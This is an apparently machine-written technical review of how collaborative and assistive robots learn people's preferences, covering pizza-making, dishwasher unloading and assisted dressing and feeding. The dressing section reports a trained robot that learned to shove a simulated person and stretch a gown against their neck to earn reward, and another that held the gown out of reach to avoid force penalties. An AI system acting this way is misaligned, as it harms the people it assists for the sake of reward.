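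These figures are averages over three levels of rationality ($\beta$ = 0.1, 1 and 10), which applied both to the person's actions and to the robot's assumptions about the two kinds of feedback. With combined feedback, the error was 0.08 at $\beta=1$ and 0.09 at $\beta=10$. The worst error was 0.44, with buttons alone at $\beta=0.1$, because the robot assumed the button presses were almost random and so made little use of them. The simulated person's presses were always perfect, so this result is not evidence that careless people are hard to learn from.

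A second experiment tested wrong assumptions. The person's actions had a true $\beta$ of 1 (less rational) or 10 (more rational), and the robot assumed either the right value or the other one. Assuming the wrong value significantly increased the error, especially when the true value was 1 and the robot assumed 10. The assumption about the buttons mattered less. The error was 0.10 with $\beta_{\text{exp}}=10$, which was closer to the perfect presses, and 0.12 with $\beta_{\text{exp}}=1$. Getting both assumptions wrong led to a larger error than getting only one wrong.

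If the robot overestimates a person's rationality, a single slip can convince it of the wrong preference, and less rational people slip often. If cheese and sauce are equally useful and $\lambda=0.5$, someone who wants the cheese first but has a $\beta$ of 1 will add the sauce first 38% of the time. Underestimating rationality does less harm here. If the person has a $\beta$ of 10 and the robot assumes 1, the robot will need more observations, but its estimate will usually move in the right direction.

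With the goal reward in the likelihood, a wrong $\beta$ can also make the robot infer a preference that isn't there. Take a person who doesn't care about the order and has a $\beta$ of 1. If the cheese is worth 1 more than the sauce for the task, they add the cheese 73% of the time. A robot that assumes $\beta=10$ expects someone without preferences to add the cheese almost every time, so it explains the exceptions with a weight of −1.8, a strong preference for sauce. If the person's $\beta$ is 10 and the robot assumes 1, it infers a strong preference for cheese. Choices between equally useful ingredients would help correct both errors, because someone without a preference would choose each about half the time.

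### What happened with real people

Candon and colleagues then tested PIE with 21 people, 16 of them students. A robot arm passed the ingredients, while a small table-top robot called Shutter explained the task and occasionally reminded participants to give feedback. Each participant made a practice pizza, chose a preference from a set that the experimenter explained, talked through hypothetical situations to check their understanding of it, and then made three pizzas with the robot. The researchers used the practice pizza to fit a separate $\beta_{\text{imp}}$ and $\beta_{\text{exp}}$ for each person. One pizza provides little data for fitting two parameters, and the simulations suggest that errors in them matter.

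The conflict rate in the table below is a second measure of how well the robot learned the preference. The researchers simulated a robot that always took the best action according to the learned weights, and counted how often this differed from the best action according to the true weights. A less accurate estimate does not always cause more conflicts. If the true weight on "cheese first" is 1, an estimate of 0.2 is far off but still leads the robot to break a tie correctly. If the true weight is 0.1, an estimate of −0.1 is closer but reverses the order.

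| Feedback used | Weight error, simulation (10 pizzas) | Weight error, people (3 pizzas) | Conflict rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 0.466 |
| Person's actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 0.333 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 0.364 |

Combined feedback again had the lowest weight error, but the overall difference among the three conditions wasn't statistically significant ($p=0.07$). Buttons alone did significantly worse than the average of all three ($p=0.037$). Candon and colleagues did not compare the conditions in pairs, and they advise caution in interpreting the result. The person's actions alone had the lowest conflict rate, but the difference from combined feedback was only about half the standard error of either rate. The study gives some evidence that buttons alone are a poor way to learn the preference, but little that adding them to the person's actions helps.

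The errors were also much larger than in simulation, perhaps partly because the participants made three pizzas instead of ten. Real button presses can also be sparse, whereas the simulated person pressed at every step. Real choices may fit the Boltzmann model badly, and people may follow a preference they have just picked from a list less closely than a taste of their own.

Candon and colleagues ran the learning offline, on data recorded while the robot acted on the goal reward alone, so participants never worked with a robot that used a learned preference. The study tests how well PIE can estimate a preference, but not whether people work better with a robot that follows the combined reward or whether they behave differently once it starts adapting to them.

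### Stated and inferred preferences

A button press is direct feedback on the robot's behaviour, whereas the person's actions are informative about the robot's part only through the shared weights. But a disapproval doesn't identify which feature the person objected to. If the robot passes the sauce while two ingredients are already on the workspace, the press could be about the order or the crowding. Words can help. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* starts from the idea that people who say which features matter to them also imply that the others don't. If someone says "I didn't want the sauce yet", a robot that reasons this way could reduce the weight on crowding as well as increase the weight on order. Neither PIE's buttons nor the person's own actions can convey this, and the actions can also mislead the robot when something outside the feature list influences the person's choice.

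When stated and inferred preferences disagree, the robot multiplies the likelihoods of the two kinds of evidence, and the rationality coefficient it assumes for each determines which counts for more. Suppose cheese and sauce are the only options for both partners and are equally useful. The person adds the cheese first, but disapproves when the robot passes the cheese first. With $\lambda=0.5$ and both coefficients at 2, the two observations cancel and the belief in $w=+1$ stays at 0.50. If $\beta_{\text{exp}}$ is 10 instead, the belief drops to 0.02, and it would take four more observations of the person adding the cheese first to bring it back to 0.50.

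Neither answer is satisfactory if the person really wants the cheese first for themselves and the sauce first from the robot. In the first case, the best-fitting weight is 0, which also describes someone with no preference, so the robot can't tell that this person has two strong preferences in opposite directions. It would have to detect that the button presses and the actions each form a consistent pattern, and then either fit separate weights or ask the person, but PIE does neither.

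Silence is harder to interpret, and PIE ignores it. A person who watches the robot pass the cheese and says nothing may well be content, but they may also have their hands full. In *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, the dissertation that includes the PIE study, Candon (2026) describes when people choose to give feedback as an open question. Most existing simulations of human teachers assume that the person is only teaching, or that there are clear moments to respond. A continuous task may have no such moments, and what the person expects the robot to do may affect whether they respond at all.

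In an earlier experiment with a cooperative video game, Candon found that the wording and timing of a robot's reminders also affected how people gave feedback and how they felt about giving it. *Pack It My Way* (2026) points out that most studies assume a direct exchange between a human teacher and a robot learner, and don't isolate the effect of an intermediary on what people communicate. In the pizza study, Shutter asked for the feedback while another robot did the work, so some of the button presses may reflect how people responded to Shutter.

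Robots can also use reactions that people don't intend as messages and that aren't actions in the task. Candon used facial expressions, gaze and head position to help predict which robot behaviour people preferred. In a photography task, participants became slightly less expressive over the session, although they became more expressive within each short series of robot actions. A robot that interpreted a less expressive face as indifference could therefore misread people later in a session. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) converts brain signals into a continuous reward. In simulation, a robot arm trained this way to move objects around obstacles did significantly better than one rewarded only occasionally, and about as well as one with a detailed reward. The experiment shows that brain signals can replace a task reward, which the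 pizza robot already has, but it did not test whether they reveal how a particular person wants the task done.

### Demonstrations, corrections and interventions

People can also show the robot what to do. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2024) give the example of someone teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg. The person first guides the arm through the whole movement to demonstrate the outline of the task. When the robot later holds the leg at the wrong angle, the person pushes the arm to correct that part of the movement. Eventually, the person may rank several of the robot's attempts.

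If the features are known, all three can go into one Bayesian update:

$$P(w\mid D,C,Q)\propto P(D\mid w)\,P(C\mid w)\,P(Q\mid w)\,P(w)$$

Here $D$, $C$ and $Q$ are the demonstrations, corrections and rankings. Like PIE, this formula assumes that each piece of feedback is independent evidence given the weights. If someone corrects the robot and also presses "disapprove" for the same mistake, the robot counts one opinion twice.

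A correction would be a useful addition to PIE, because it identifies both the rejected action and its replacement. In the earlier example with five equally useful ingredients, if the robot passes the sauce and the person disapproves, its belief in "cheese first" rises only from 0.50 to 0.52, because the person might have wanted any of the other four. If the person instead redirects the arm to the cheese, and the robot treats this as a choice of cheese over sauce, the belief rises to 0.73.

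Mehta and Losey's own method does not assume known features. It trains a group of neural networks to give the person's input a higher reward than slightly altered versions of the same movement. In their user study, the robot's movements matched the intended tasks better than those of the baseline methods, and participants preferred working with it. The drawback is that a robot like the one in the pizza task would have to relearn the goal as well as learn the preference.

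The timing of a correction is also evidence of what the person prefers. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) analysed 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Under one model, the person preferred the corrected movement to the one it replaced. Under another, the person saw the robot's behaviour as getting worse at every moment up to the correction. Comparing the corrected movement with the planned one point by point worked well for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. The second model was better at predicting when they would step in, and a combination of the two did well at both.

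This suggests that robots which learn only from corrections are ignoring useful data. But the corrections in the experiment reflect the task goal more than personal taste. The models worked about as well on people who were not in the training data, as one would expect if most participants judged the robot by similar standards. Wang also didn't use the learned values to control a robot, so nobody yet knows whether doing so would reduce how many corrections people have to make.

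Wang compared the combined model with MILE, an existing method that also learns from the moments when a person does not intervene. MILE assumes that people intervene when what they would prefer is better than what they expect from the robot by more than some threshold. The same idea could help interpret silence in the pizza task, with a high threshold for someone who is busy. Wang's combined model did significantly better on both tests, but MILE was designed to learn policies, and Wang had to adapt it to learn values.

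Interventions can also teach a robot about situations it hasn't reached yet. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents a method for simulated driving and robot manipulation that shows the person where the robot is heading. If the person takes over, the method assumes they would prefer their own action to the robot's in both the current state and the next few predicted states. With a real person supervising the driving task, the car learned to complete 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps, of which the person controlled 2,900. The next best method reached 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human control. Looking four steps ahead worked best. Beyond that, the person's correction was less and less likely to suit the predicted situation.

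Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the best action and performs it accurately. They also train the car's policy directly, without a reward, so their method does not distinguish between a takeover that prevents a crash and one by a passenger who wants a gentler turn. With a known goal reward, a robot could treat these differently, as PIE does with the olives and the cheese. A takeover on a clear road would be much stronger evidence of a preference than one just before a crash, which the goal would easily explain.

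## What if the preference is about who does which part of the job?

In the pizza task, each partner has a fixed role, so the robot never has to learn which steps the person would rather do themselves. When two partners unload a dishwasher, either could unload almost any item. In the dishwasher example from Zhao and colleagues, the person wants to unload the glasses and china but is happy to leave the cutlery to the robot. The robot can most safely unload the plates, which stand upright in the rack. A good split gives the robot the plates and cutlery and leaves the glasses and the rest of the china to the person. The robot has to work this out while both partners are already unloading.

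### A reward for each partner's own work

The team's reward in this framework is a sum of three terms:

$$R(s,a_R,a_H)=R^{\text{goal}}(s,a_R,a_H)+R^{\text{own}}_R(s,a_R)+R^{\text{own}}_H(s,a_H)$$

$R^{\text{own}}_R$ measures how well an action suits the robot, and $R^{\text{own}}_H$ measures how much the person likes doing an action themselves. The person knows all three terms, and the robot knows all but $R^{\text{own}}_H$. The reward has no trade-off weight, so the relative sizes of the terms determine how much each one counts.

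The person's term covers only their own actions, so it gives the robot no reason to avoid the glasses if the person goes out and leaves the robot to finish.

Zhao and colleagues argue that keeping the two private terms apart lets one robot pass on what it has learned to another with different abilities. People may behave differently around the new robot even though their preferences are the same. The dishwasher example shows a limit to this, because the preference there comes from distrust of a particular robot and might change with a better gripper.

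### What a person's choice of work reveals

What someone takes on depends partly on what they expect the robot to do. Zhao and colleagues assume that the person expects the best possible response. For each candidate set of personal values, $\theta$, the robot scores the person's action by the reward the team would get if the robot then did the most helpful thing:

$$r_{\text{best}}(s,a_H;\theta)=\max_{a_R}R(s,a_R,a_H;\theta)$$

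Suppose the dishwasher holds one cup and three bowls, and unloading any of them earns a goal reward of 1. The robot's term is 7 for the cup and 4 for a bowl. The person slightly prefers cups, valuing the cup at 5 and a bowl at 4. If the person takes the cup and the robot takes a bowl, the total reward is 11. If the person takes a bowl and the robot takes the cup, the total is 13. So the person takes a bowl, and a robot that left its own strengths out of the calculation would wrongly conclude that the person prefers bowls.

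The robot then updates its belief with the Boltzmann model, but Zhao and colleagues first simplify the rewards. An action scores 0.9 if it is the best one under a candidate set of values and 0.1 if it isn't. They do this because a person who simply picks the best action will pick it whether it is better by a little or a lot. With $\beta=1$, an action that is best under one candidate but not under another changes the odds between them by a factor of about 2.2. If the robot starts out undecided between "cup 10, bowl 4" and "cup 4, bowl 10", and the person takes the cup, its belief in the first rises to 69%. The unsimplified rewards would have raised it to over 99%. The simplification makes the robot less vulnerable to a single slip, but it also discards evidence about how strongly the person feels.

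The calculation assumes that the person knows what the robot is good at and trusts it to respond well, which may not be true of a new user. In van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024), *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*, a person and a robot move an object together, and the robot assumes that the person expects it to follow its current policy. This also assumes that people know more than they can, as van der Spaa and colleagues acknowledge. But if the robot assumed that people expect it to act at random, it would have much more difficulty learning any plan that requires people to rely on it.

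### Holding back in order to learn

BaL, the basic version of the learner, chooses the action with the highest expected team reward under its current belief. This can stop it from learning. In the cup-and-bowls example, a robot that is undecided between the two kinds of person averages their values, so it estimates that the person values cups and bowls equally, at 7 each. The robot does better with the cup, so it takes the cup. The person then has only bowls to choose from, so their choice doesn't show which kind of person they are.

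The table shows the team's total if the robot reaches first and learns from what the person does next. (Zhao and colleagues' own totals for the left-hand column are each one lower, with the same difference between them.)

| Robot starts with | Person's values: cup 10, bowl 4 | Person's values: cup 4, bowl 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The cup | 23 | 35 |
| A bowl | 26 | 35 |

If the person prefers bowls, starting with a bowl doesn't reduce the team's reward, because the robot can still take the cup on its next turn. If the person prefers cups, starting with a bowl increases the reward by 3.

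An extended version, BaISL, adds a bonus for actions that are likely to be informative. It picks the robot action that maximises

$$\sum_{a_H}\hat\pi_H(a_H\mid s)\,\big[Q(s,a_R,a_H,b)+\alpha\,I(b,s,a_R)\big]$$

where $\hat\pi_H$ is the predicted behaviour of the person, $Q$ is the expected future team reward under the belief $b$, and $I$ is the information bonus. To compute the bonus, the robot looks at the states its action could lead to, finds the most revealing choice the person could make in each, and works out how much that choice would reduce its uncertainty. The person may not make that choice, but they will at least have the opportunity.

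The factor $\alpha$ switches the bonus off once the most probable candidates all predict the same action from the person. The robot may still be unsure of the exact values at that point, but the difference no longer affects what it expects the person to do. (The printed formula for $\alpha$ does the opposite, since it is zero when the candidates disagree, so anyone implementing the method should follow the description in words.)

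As the table shows, a robot that accounted for everything it might learn when planning would start with the bowl even without a bonus. The bonus substitutes for that planning. It takes less computation but accounts for only the next state.

### How well it worked

Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on 100 random configurations of a simulated clearing task. Each configuration had six rounds, each with three objects: one heavy and fragile, one heavy and sturdy, and one light and fragile. The reward was 2 for clearing an object and −1 for each step. The person's private values were random numbers from 1 to 10, and the robot's were the same numbers in a different order. The robot knew which numbers the person had, but not which action each belonged to. This made learning much easier than in the pizza task, where the robot had to estimate eight weights from scratch.

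With these numbers, preferences can outweigh the task. The light object adds 2 to the goal reward whoever clears it, but one partner may value clearing it up to 9 more than the other does. The best plan could therefore take several extra steps to leave it to the right partner. The main measure was the percentage of the best possible team reward, so a low score could mean that the team cleared everything but divided the work badly.

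The light object is also the only one that the partners can assign to just one of them, because the heavy ones need both. For the heavy objects, the robot mainly has to predict which object the person will go for next, so the task is partly a test of coordination.

There were three kinds of simulated person. One expected the robot to respond optimally, as the learner assumes. Another treated the robot's actions as random. The third deliberately taught the robot, considering how each action would change the robot's beliefs. Each kind had a perfectly rational version and a noisier one with $\beta=1$.

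With rational people who weren't teaching, both BaL and BaISL reached the best possible reward in later rounds. This included people who treated the robot as random, even though the learner's model of them was wrong. With people who taught, an existing method by Fisac and colleagues did better because it models people as teachers. The same pattern held for noisier people. So the learner can tolerate some errors in its model of what people expect from it, but it makes poor use of deliberate teaching.

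Seeking information did not significantly improve performance in the clearing task. BaISL lost reward in the first round, or in the first two rounds with noisier people, partly because it sometimes did nothing so it could watch the person. BaISL helped mainly when both partners preferred the same object and the person valued it more.

The results were better in a second task, a simplified space game in which one partner acts as bait while the other shoots the enemy. Once one partner is in position as bait, the other can't take that role. In one case, the person strongly preferred to be the bait and the robot only slightly preferred it. With BaL, the robot took the role immediately, so the person had to shoot and the robot learned nothing. With BaISL, the robot waited one turn, saw what the person wanted, and achieved the best possible reward. Across 20 configurations, BaISL consistently did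 better than BaL. Watching first seems most useful when the robot's move would prevent the person from making the choice the robot needs to observe.

Five people then played a version of the clearing task on a computer, with each of four robots. In the third and final round, teams with BaISL earned 86% of the best possible reward, compared with 72% for BaL and 48% for the method that relies on teaching. Participants also rated the collaboration with BaISL and BaL as more fluent. Zhao and colleagues did not run statistical tests on such a small sample. The low score for the method that relies on teaching may mean that people busy with a task don't stop to teach, but five people are too few to establish this.

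### Does splitting the reward help?

The fourth robot learned a single reward for the whole team using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for finding a reward that explains the observed behaviour while assuming as little else as possible. It learned from the partners' joint actions, without being given the goal reward or the robot's own term.

In the pilot study, teams with this robot earned 62% of the best possible reward in the last round, less than teams with either split learner. They did badly in the first round, because the method needs successful examples before it can learn, and then improved. The split learners also beat it in the simulated clearing task when paired with rational people who treated the robot as random. This was the only case in which none of the robots had the right model of the person. BaISL also beat it in the space game.

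This is the most direct evidence that a split reward helps, but the comparison gave the split learners other advantages. They knew the list of values the person might have, and they used a different inference method. Part of their lead may come from the list alone. A fairer comparison would give the same learner the same data and the same list of possible values, and change only whether it knows the goal.

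The tests also left out changes in the goal or the kinds of object, where a split should help most. Every round of the simulated task started with the same ones, so a robot that confused the goal with the preference rarely performed worse as a result. In the earlier example of the three pizzas with olives, the confusion does harm only when the fourth recipe has no olives.

### Earlier robots that learned how a team should work

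Robots learned people's preferences about teamwork before anyone gave the person's share of the work its own reward. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) starts from the observation that people's preferences vary widely but they use only a few overall strategies. In the paper's main task, a person places three screws and a robot drills them. For the demonstrations, 18 people swapped roles with the robot to show it how they wanted the drilling done.

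An algorithm grouped the 54 recorded sequences by which actions tended to follow which, without a preset number of groups. It found two types of people, "safe" people who wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place and "efficient" people who wanted it to drill each screw immediately. When the researchers left out each participant in turn and then classified that person, the classification matched an expert's label 96.5% of the time.

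The robot learned one reward for each type and then only had to work out which type a new person was. This is much faster than learning a separate model for each person, an approach that *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes as potentially tedious for complex tasks. The drawback is that someone who fits neither type gets the nearest one. The roles also stayed fixed, so the preference was about when the robot should do its part. Each type's reward combined finishing the job with doing it the preferred way, so a new job would require new demonstrations.

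In 2017, Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes, in *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, separated the two and let the preference cover both partners' actions. Their robot knows the task and computes how valuable each decision is for completing it. It then learns a correction from feedback:

$$Q_{\text{full}}(s,d)=Q_{\text{task}}(s,d)+Q_{\text{pref}}(s,d)$$

A decision $d$ can start an activity by either the robot or the person. If the decision with the highest value starts an activity by the person, the robot leaves the next move to them. In one simulated task, the partners stack red and blue blocks, and the person dislikes picking up blue ones. A robot that has learned this takes the blue blocks itself whenever that doesn't slow down the stacking.

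This resembles the sum of a goal and a preference reward, but Munzer and colleagues add values, which include future consequences. The correction could therefore become wrong if the task changes enough to alter those consequences. It still helped after a small change in the simulation, when the researchers added a red block after 50 rounds. A robot that kept its learned preferences adapted faster than one that had to relearn them. This is some evidence for keeping the preference separate, though they didn't compare it with a single learned reward.

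They also tested the method with a real two-armed robot that helped one user assemble a toolbox. The robot learned separately from 25 random subsets of the data and asked before acting if the results disagreed too much. The user had to correct its suggestions 19 times during the first assembly and 5 times during the fourth, which started with one piece already in a different place. Each correction took more work than pressing a disapproval button, because the user had to tell the robot what it should have done.

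### Letting people say what they want to do

Much of the work on adaptive allocation focuses on learning what people can do rather than what they want to do. One system described in the review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) estimates a person's capabilities from past results and gives each new task to whichever partner is expected to earn the team more reward. Language models have also made it easier for people to state their preferences directly. A 2024 system in the same review uses one to turn a remark such as "I have a headache" into a larger penalty for giving that person any task that would make it worse.

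The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* also estimates how willing the person is to help, based on the conversation so far. It divides the person's effort by the probability that they will agree. Suppose a step would take the robot 60 seconds on average, allowing for failures, and the person 20 seconds, and that the robot counts human time double. If the person has an 80% chance of agreeing, the result is 50, which is less than the robot's 60, so the robot asks for help. At 50%, the result is 80, so the robot does the step itself.

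In a study with 18 people, this robot completed 78% of the household tasks, compared with 28% for one controlled by a language model alone, and 14 participants preferred it. But people did 40% of the steps when working with this robot and only 18% with the other. Much of the improvement came from the robot's ability to identify steps it couldn't do, so the study provides little evidence about the value of respecting people's preferences.

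*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the person do any step at any time. The robot assigns work only to itself. A language model converts a spoken request, such as "Work on the man, I work on the tree", into a cost for each step: 0.01 if the person wants the robot to do it, 100 if they want to do it themselves, and 1 if they haven't said. The robot multiplies this by other costs, including one that is lower for objects further from the person's hand, and picks the step with the lowest result above zero. A cost of zero means the step is unavailable, for instance because the robot can't do it or someone has already done it.

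Multiplying avoids choosing a trade-off weight, and a single zero blocks an unsafe or impossible step, which a weighted sum can't guarantee. But a step the person has reserved gets a penalty of 100, not a zero, so a robot that finishes its own half early will start on the person's half. Some people would welcome that, and others would feel that the robot had ignored their request.

In the user study, 14 people assembled two figures from 14 flat pieces, once with this system and once with a robot that assigned steps to both partners. Twelve preferred this system. They found the robot significantly more predictable and felt less frustrated, and the teams finished sooner. Participants placed an average of 8.7 pieces when they could choose and 7 when the robot assigned them, which may explain some of the time saved. With the other robot, people could neither state a preference nor choose their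 own steps, so the benefit may have come mostly from the freedom to choose.

No two participants divided the work the same way when free to choose. This suggests that a fixed allocation would suit few of them, although people who don't care which piece they place will also vary. A robot could distinguish preference from indifference by checking whether someone repeats their choices, which is the kind of evidence Zhao and colleagues' learner accumulates. Merlo and colleagues' system uses a person's choices to track the remaining work, but doesn't learn the person's preferences from them.

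People may also have preferences about who makes the decisions. *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (2024) describes a robot that keeps estimating whether its partner wants to lead or follow and plans its own work accordingly. The robot can take back the lead if the person performs poorly, even if the person would rather keep leading.

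## What if the preference is about how the robot touches and moves a person?

When a robot feeds, bathes or dresses someone, the goal is usually clear, such as getting food into the mouth or a sleeve onto the arm. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes that the goals of physical assistance are often objective, while people differ in how they want a robot to reach them. One person may want the spoon to come slowly, and another may mind spills more than a firm touch. The relevant features are force, speed and contact, which mostly describe the robot's behaviour rather than the person's. The person's own actions therefore reveal less about these preferences than adding the cheese first reveals about how someone likes to make a pizza. Mistakes are also more serious, because a robot that tries out different forces to see which one somebody likes may hurt them.

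### Dressing with and without a penalty for force

In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot and a simulated person to put a hospital gown or a T-shirt on the person. They gave the two agents separate neural networks but the same reward, and trained them together with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward.

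They began with a reward that had worked for simulated people dressing themselves. It increased as a limb moved further into the garment and decreased for deformed cloth and awkward postures, but it had no term for force on the person. The robot learned to shove the person and stretch the gown against their neck, since both helped it make progress.

Clegg and colleagues made two changes. They capped the progress reward once the sleeve was far enough up the arm, so the robot gained nothing by pulling further. They also added a penalty for force:

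$$r_{\text{force}}(s)=-\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\big(k\,(f_{\max}(s)-f_{\text{mid}})\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the largest force on the person at that moment, $f_{\text{mid}}$ is the force at which the penalty is −0.5, and $k$ sets how steeply the penalty changes with force. The penalty is close to 0 for a light touch and close to −1 for a hard push. Once the force is well above $f_{\text{mid}}$, pushing harder adds almost no further penalty. For one sleeve of the gown, the penalty had a weight of 5 and progress a weight of 40.

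This was not enough. With a fully capable simulated person, the largest force stayed below 50 newtons (roughly the weight of 5 kilograms) in only 9% of episodes. When a new policy was trained with an extra penalty proportional to the largest force, the robot never dressed the person. It held the gown just out of their reach, where it could not bump into anyone. Training the robot to dress people first and adding the extra penalty afterwards raised the share of episodes below 50 newtons to 95% for fully capable people, but only from 33% to 65% for people with weak muscles.

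Speed was easier to control. The trained robot pulled the sleeve on in about 1.5 seconds, which is faster than most people would like. Clegg and colleagues slowed it by scaling down all its movements after training, without changing the reward. At one-fifth of the original scale, dressing took 3.8 seconds and the success rate fell from 100% to 94%. A designer may therefore be able to let people set the speed directly and leave it out of the learned preference.

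In the only physical test, a PR2 robot dressed another robot's arm rather than a person's. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with the arm straight, and the force at its gripper never exceeded 8.35 newtons. The penalty is the same for everybody, so it works more like a general safety rule than one person's preference.

### Preference rewards written by hand

Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, turned this kind of penalty into a general preference reward. Their simulator has six tasks: scratching an itch, bathing someone in bed, feeding, giving a drink, dressing, and lifting an arm back onto a bed. At each step it adds a preference reward to the goal reward:

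$$R(s)=R^{\text{goal}}(s)+R^{\text{pref}}(s),\qquad R^{\text{pref}}(s)=-\sum_{i=1}^{7}\alpha_i\,w_i\,C_i(s)$$

Each $C_i$ is the cost of going against one preference, and $w_i$ is its weight. The switch $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the preference applies to the task and 0 if it doesn't.

| What the person dislikes | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fast movement of the robot's hand | 0.25 |
| Force away from the target, such as on the cheek during feeding | 0.01 |
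| Force above 10 newtons near the target | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on them | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth fast | 1 |
| Clothing that presses on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

The costs have different units, so the weights don't rank the preferences by importance. For speed, the formula adds the speeds of the left and right hands, and counts the single hand of a one-armed robot twice. If the speed preference is on and that hand moves at 0.4 metres per second, the reward falls by $0.25\times0.8=0.2$ per step, or 40 over a full 200-step episode.

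All seven terms are penalties, so the preference reward can't describe someone who likes a firm scrub. The simulated people differ in body and ability, and each has a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of motion, but they all share one set of default weights. A robot trained this way learns to be generally considerate but doesn't learn what suits a particular person.

*Assistax* allows for more variety. For speed and force, it rewards the robot for staying within the range that the person prefers:

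$$\text{Pref}(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_{\min}\le x\le x_{\max}\\[4pt] \exp\left(-\dfrac{(x-c)^2}{2h^2}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the middle of the range and $h$ is half its width. The default range for force is 1.5 to 3.5 newtons. A touch of 3 newtons therefore earns the full reward of 1, a touch of 4 newtons earns 0.32, and one of 5 newtons earns 0.04. Too light a touch loses reward as well. (As printed, the formula drops abruptly from 1 to 0.61 at the edge of the range, so a tiny excess is surprisingly expensive.) A third preference concerns the number of contacts. Each new touch after the first costs something, which discourages the robot from poking the person repeatedly.

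The designers then scale these terms so that the preference reward has a fixed maximum, which the components share in proportion to their weights. If only speed and force count, and a person weights them 3 and 1, speed accounts for three-quarters of the maximum. *Assistax* gives the maximum as 40 to 50% of the highest possible reward per step. Its published totals match this for scratching and bathing, where the preference reward is half of the combined maximum. In the other three tasks, the preference maximum is 40% of the maximum goal reward, which is only 29% of the combined maximum.

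### Training both agents on one reward

In both simulators, the person and the robot learn together and receive the same total reward. Erickson and colleagues compared this to training the robot with a person who tries to hold still. The table gives the success rates for the robot that earned the most reward in each case.

| Task | Person holds still | Person learns to help |
|---|---|---|
| Scratching an itch | 54% | 68% |
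| Bathing | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |

The average gain is 30.4 percentage points. In one scratching episode, for example, the person turned their arm so that the robot could reach an itch underneath. Some of the gain may come from comparing different robots, since the best robot changed in every task except scratching. Both columns include the preference reward, so the table shows how much a cooperative person helps but can't show the effect of including preferences.

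Unlike the pizza robot, a robot trained jointly in this way doesn't have to infer the person's preference, because the simulator calculates the preference reward and gives it to the robot at every step of training.

Another drawback is that two agents that learn together can develop habits that suit only each other. *Assistax* tested this by pairing robots with simulated people from other training runs. Some of the strategies were incompatible, and in one case an agent did well only with the partner it had trained with. The same problem could arise with a real person, who will not have trained with the robot.

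### When the robot knows the preference but can't act on it

*Assistax* also gives both agents the person's preferences directly, as a list of seven numbers with the preferred ranges and weights. When the agents trained together, their normalised scores were about the same with and without preference rewards. This suggests that a known preference doesn't make joint learning much harder, at least in tasks this simple. (To save computing time, *Assistax* simulates only rigid bodies and leaves out cloth, so it has no dressing task.)

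The robot earned much less reward with people it hadn't trained with. For each task, the researchers created 630 simulated people with different preferences, disabilities and habits, then trained a robot with five of them and tested it with the other 625. To make the test hard, they picked the five who cared most about speed for training. Almost all of the lost reward was preference reward, so the robot could still do the job, but not in the way the new people wanted. The gap shrank considerably when the robot trained with more people or with a random selection.

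The robot failed even though the new person's preferences were part of its input. Training a neural network only with people who care about speed does little to teach it what to do for someone who cares about force. The pizza robot avoids this problem because it has so few actions that, once it has estimated the weights, it can calculate the reward of each one and choose the best. A robot arm with seven joints has far too many possible movements for that, so its policy needs practice with many kinds of preference before a good estimate of the weights is useful.

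### Inferring the preference weights from interaction

Qin and colleagues hide the preference from the robot. They use the feeding, drinking and bathing tasks from *Assistive Gym* with three of its preferences, which concern spills, force away from the target, and excessive force. The four types of simulated user weight these preferences differently. One type gives excessive force a weight of 5 and spills a weight of 1, another gives them weights of 0.005 and 10, and a third gives all three preferences low weights.

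The robot starts with only the goal reward. From time to time, it measures how much it spilled and how hard it pressed in recent episodes. It then samples possible preference weights, favouring those that make the recorded behaviour look good, and blends the result with its earlier estimate. Once it succeeds at the task often enough, it adds the estimated preference reward to its own reward and continues training. The user presses no buttons and answers no questions. The idea is that behaviour becomes more consistent as training goes on, and so reveals more about what the user wants.

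A separate part of the system predicts the user's joint positions and passes the forecast to the robot's policy. It predicts ten steps ahead at the start of an episode, when the arm is far away, and five steps ahead once the arm is close.

Qin and colleagues' robot treats the joint behaviour as evidence of what the user likes, although much of that behaviour is the robot's own. If the robot presses too hard because it is still clumsy, the recorded behaviour can look as if the user doesn't mind. The pizza robot's algorithm, PIE, avoids this problem because it learns from the person's own choices and accounts for the task goal. The estimated weights in Qin and colleagues' method are also limited to a ball of radius 1, while three of the four users have a weight of 5 or 10. Unless the software rescales the weights, the robot can learn at most which preferences matter more to a user, not how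 much they matter compared with the goal. Qin and colleagues report the reward that the user received, but not how close the estimates came to the true weights.

| Robot in the feeding task | User's total reward | Penalty for excessive force | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the goal reward only | 109.1 | −4.6 | 98.8% |
| Trained on the user's true reward | 116.0 | −2.1 | 100% |
| With forecasts and inferred preferences | 118.7 | −0.3 | 100% |

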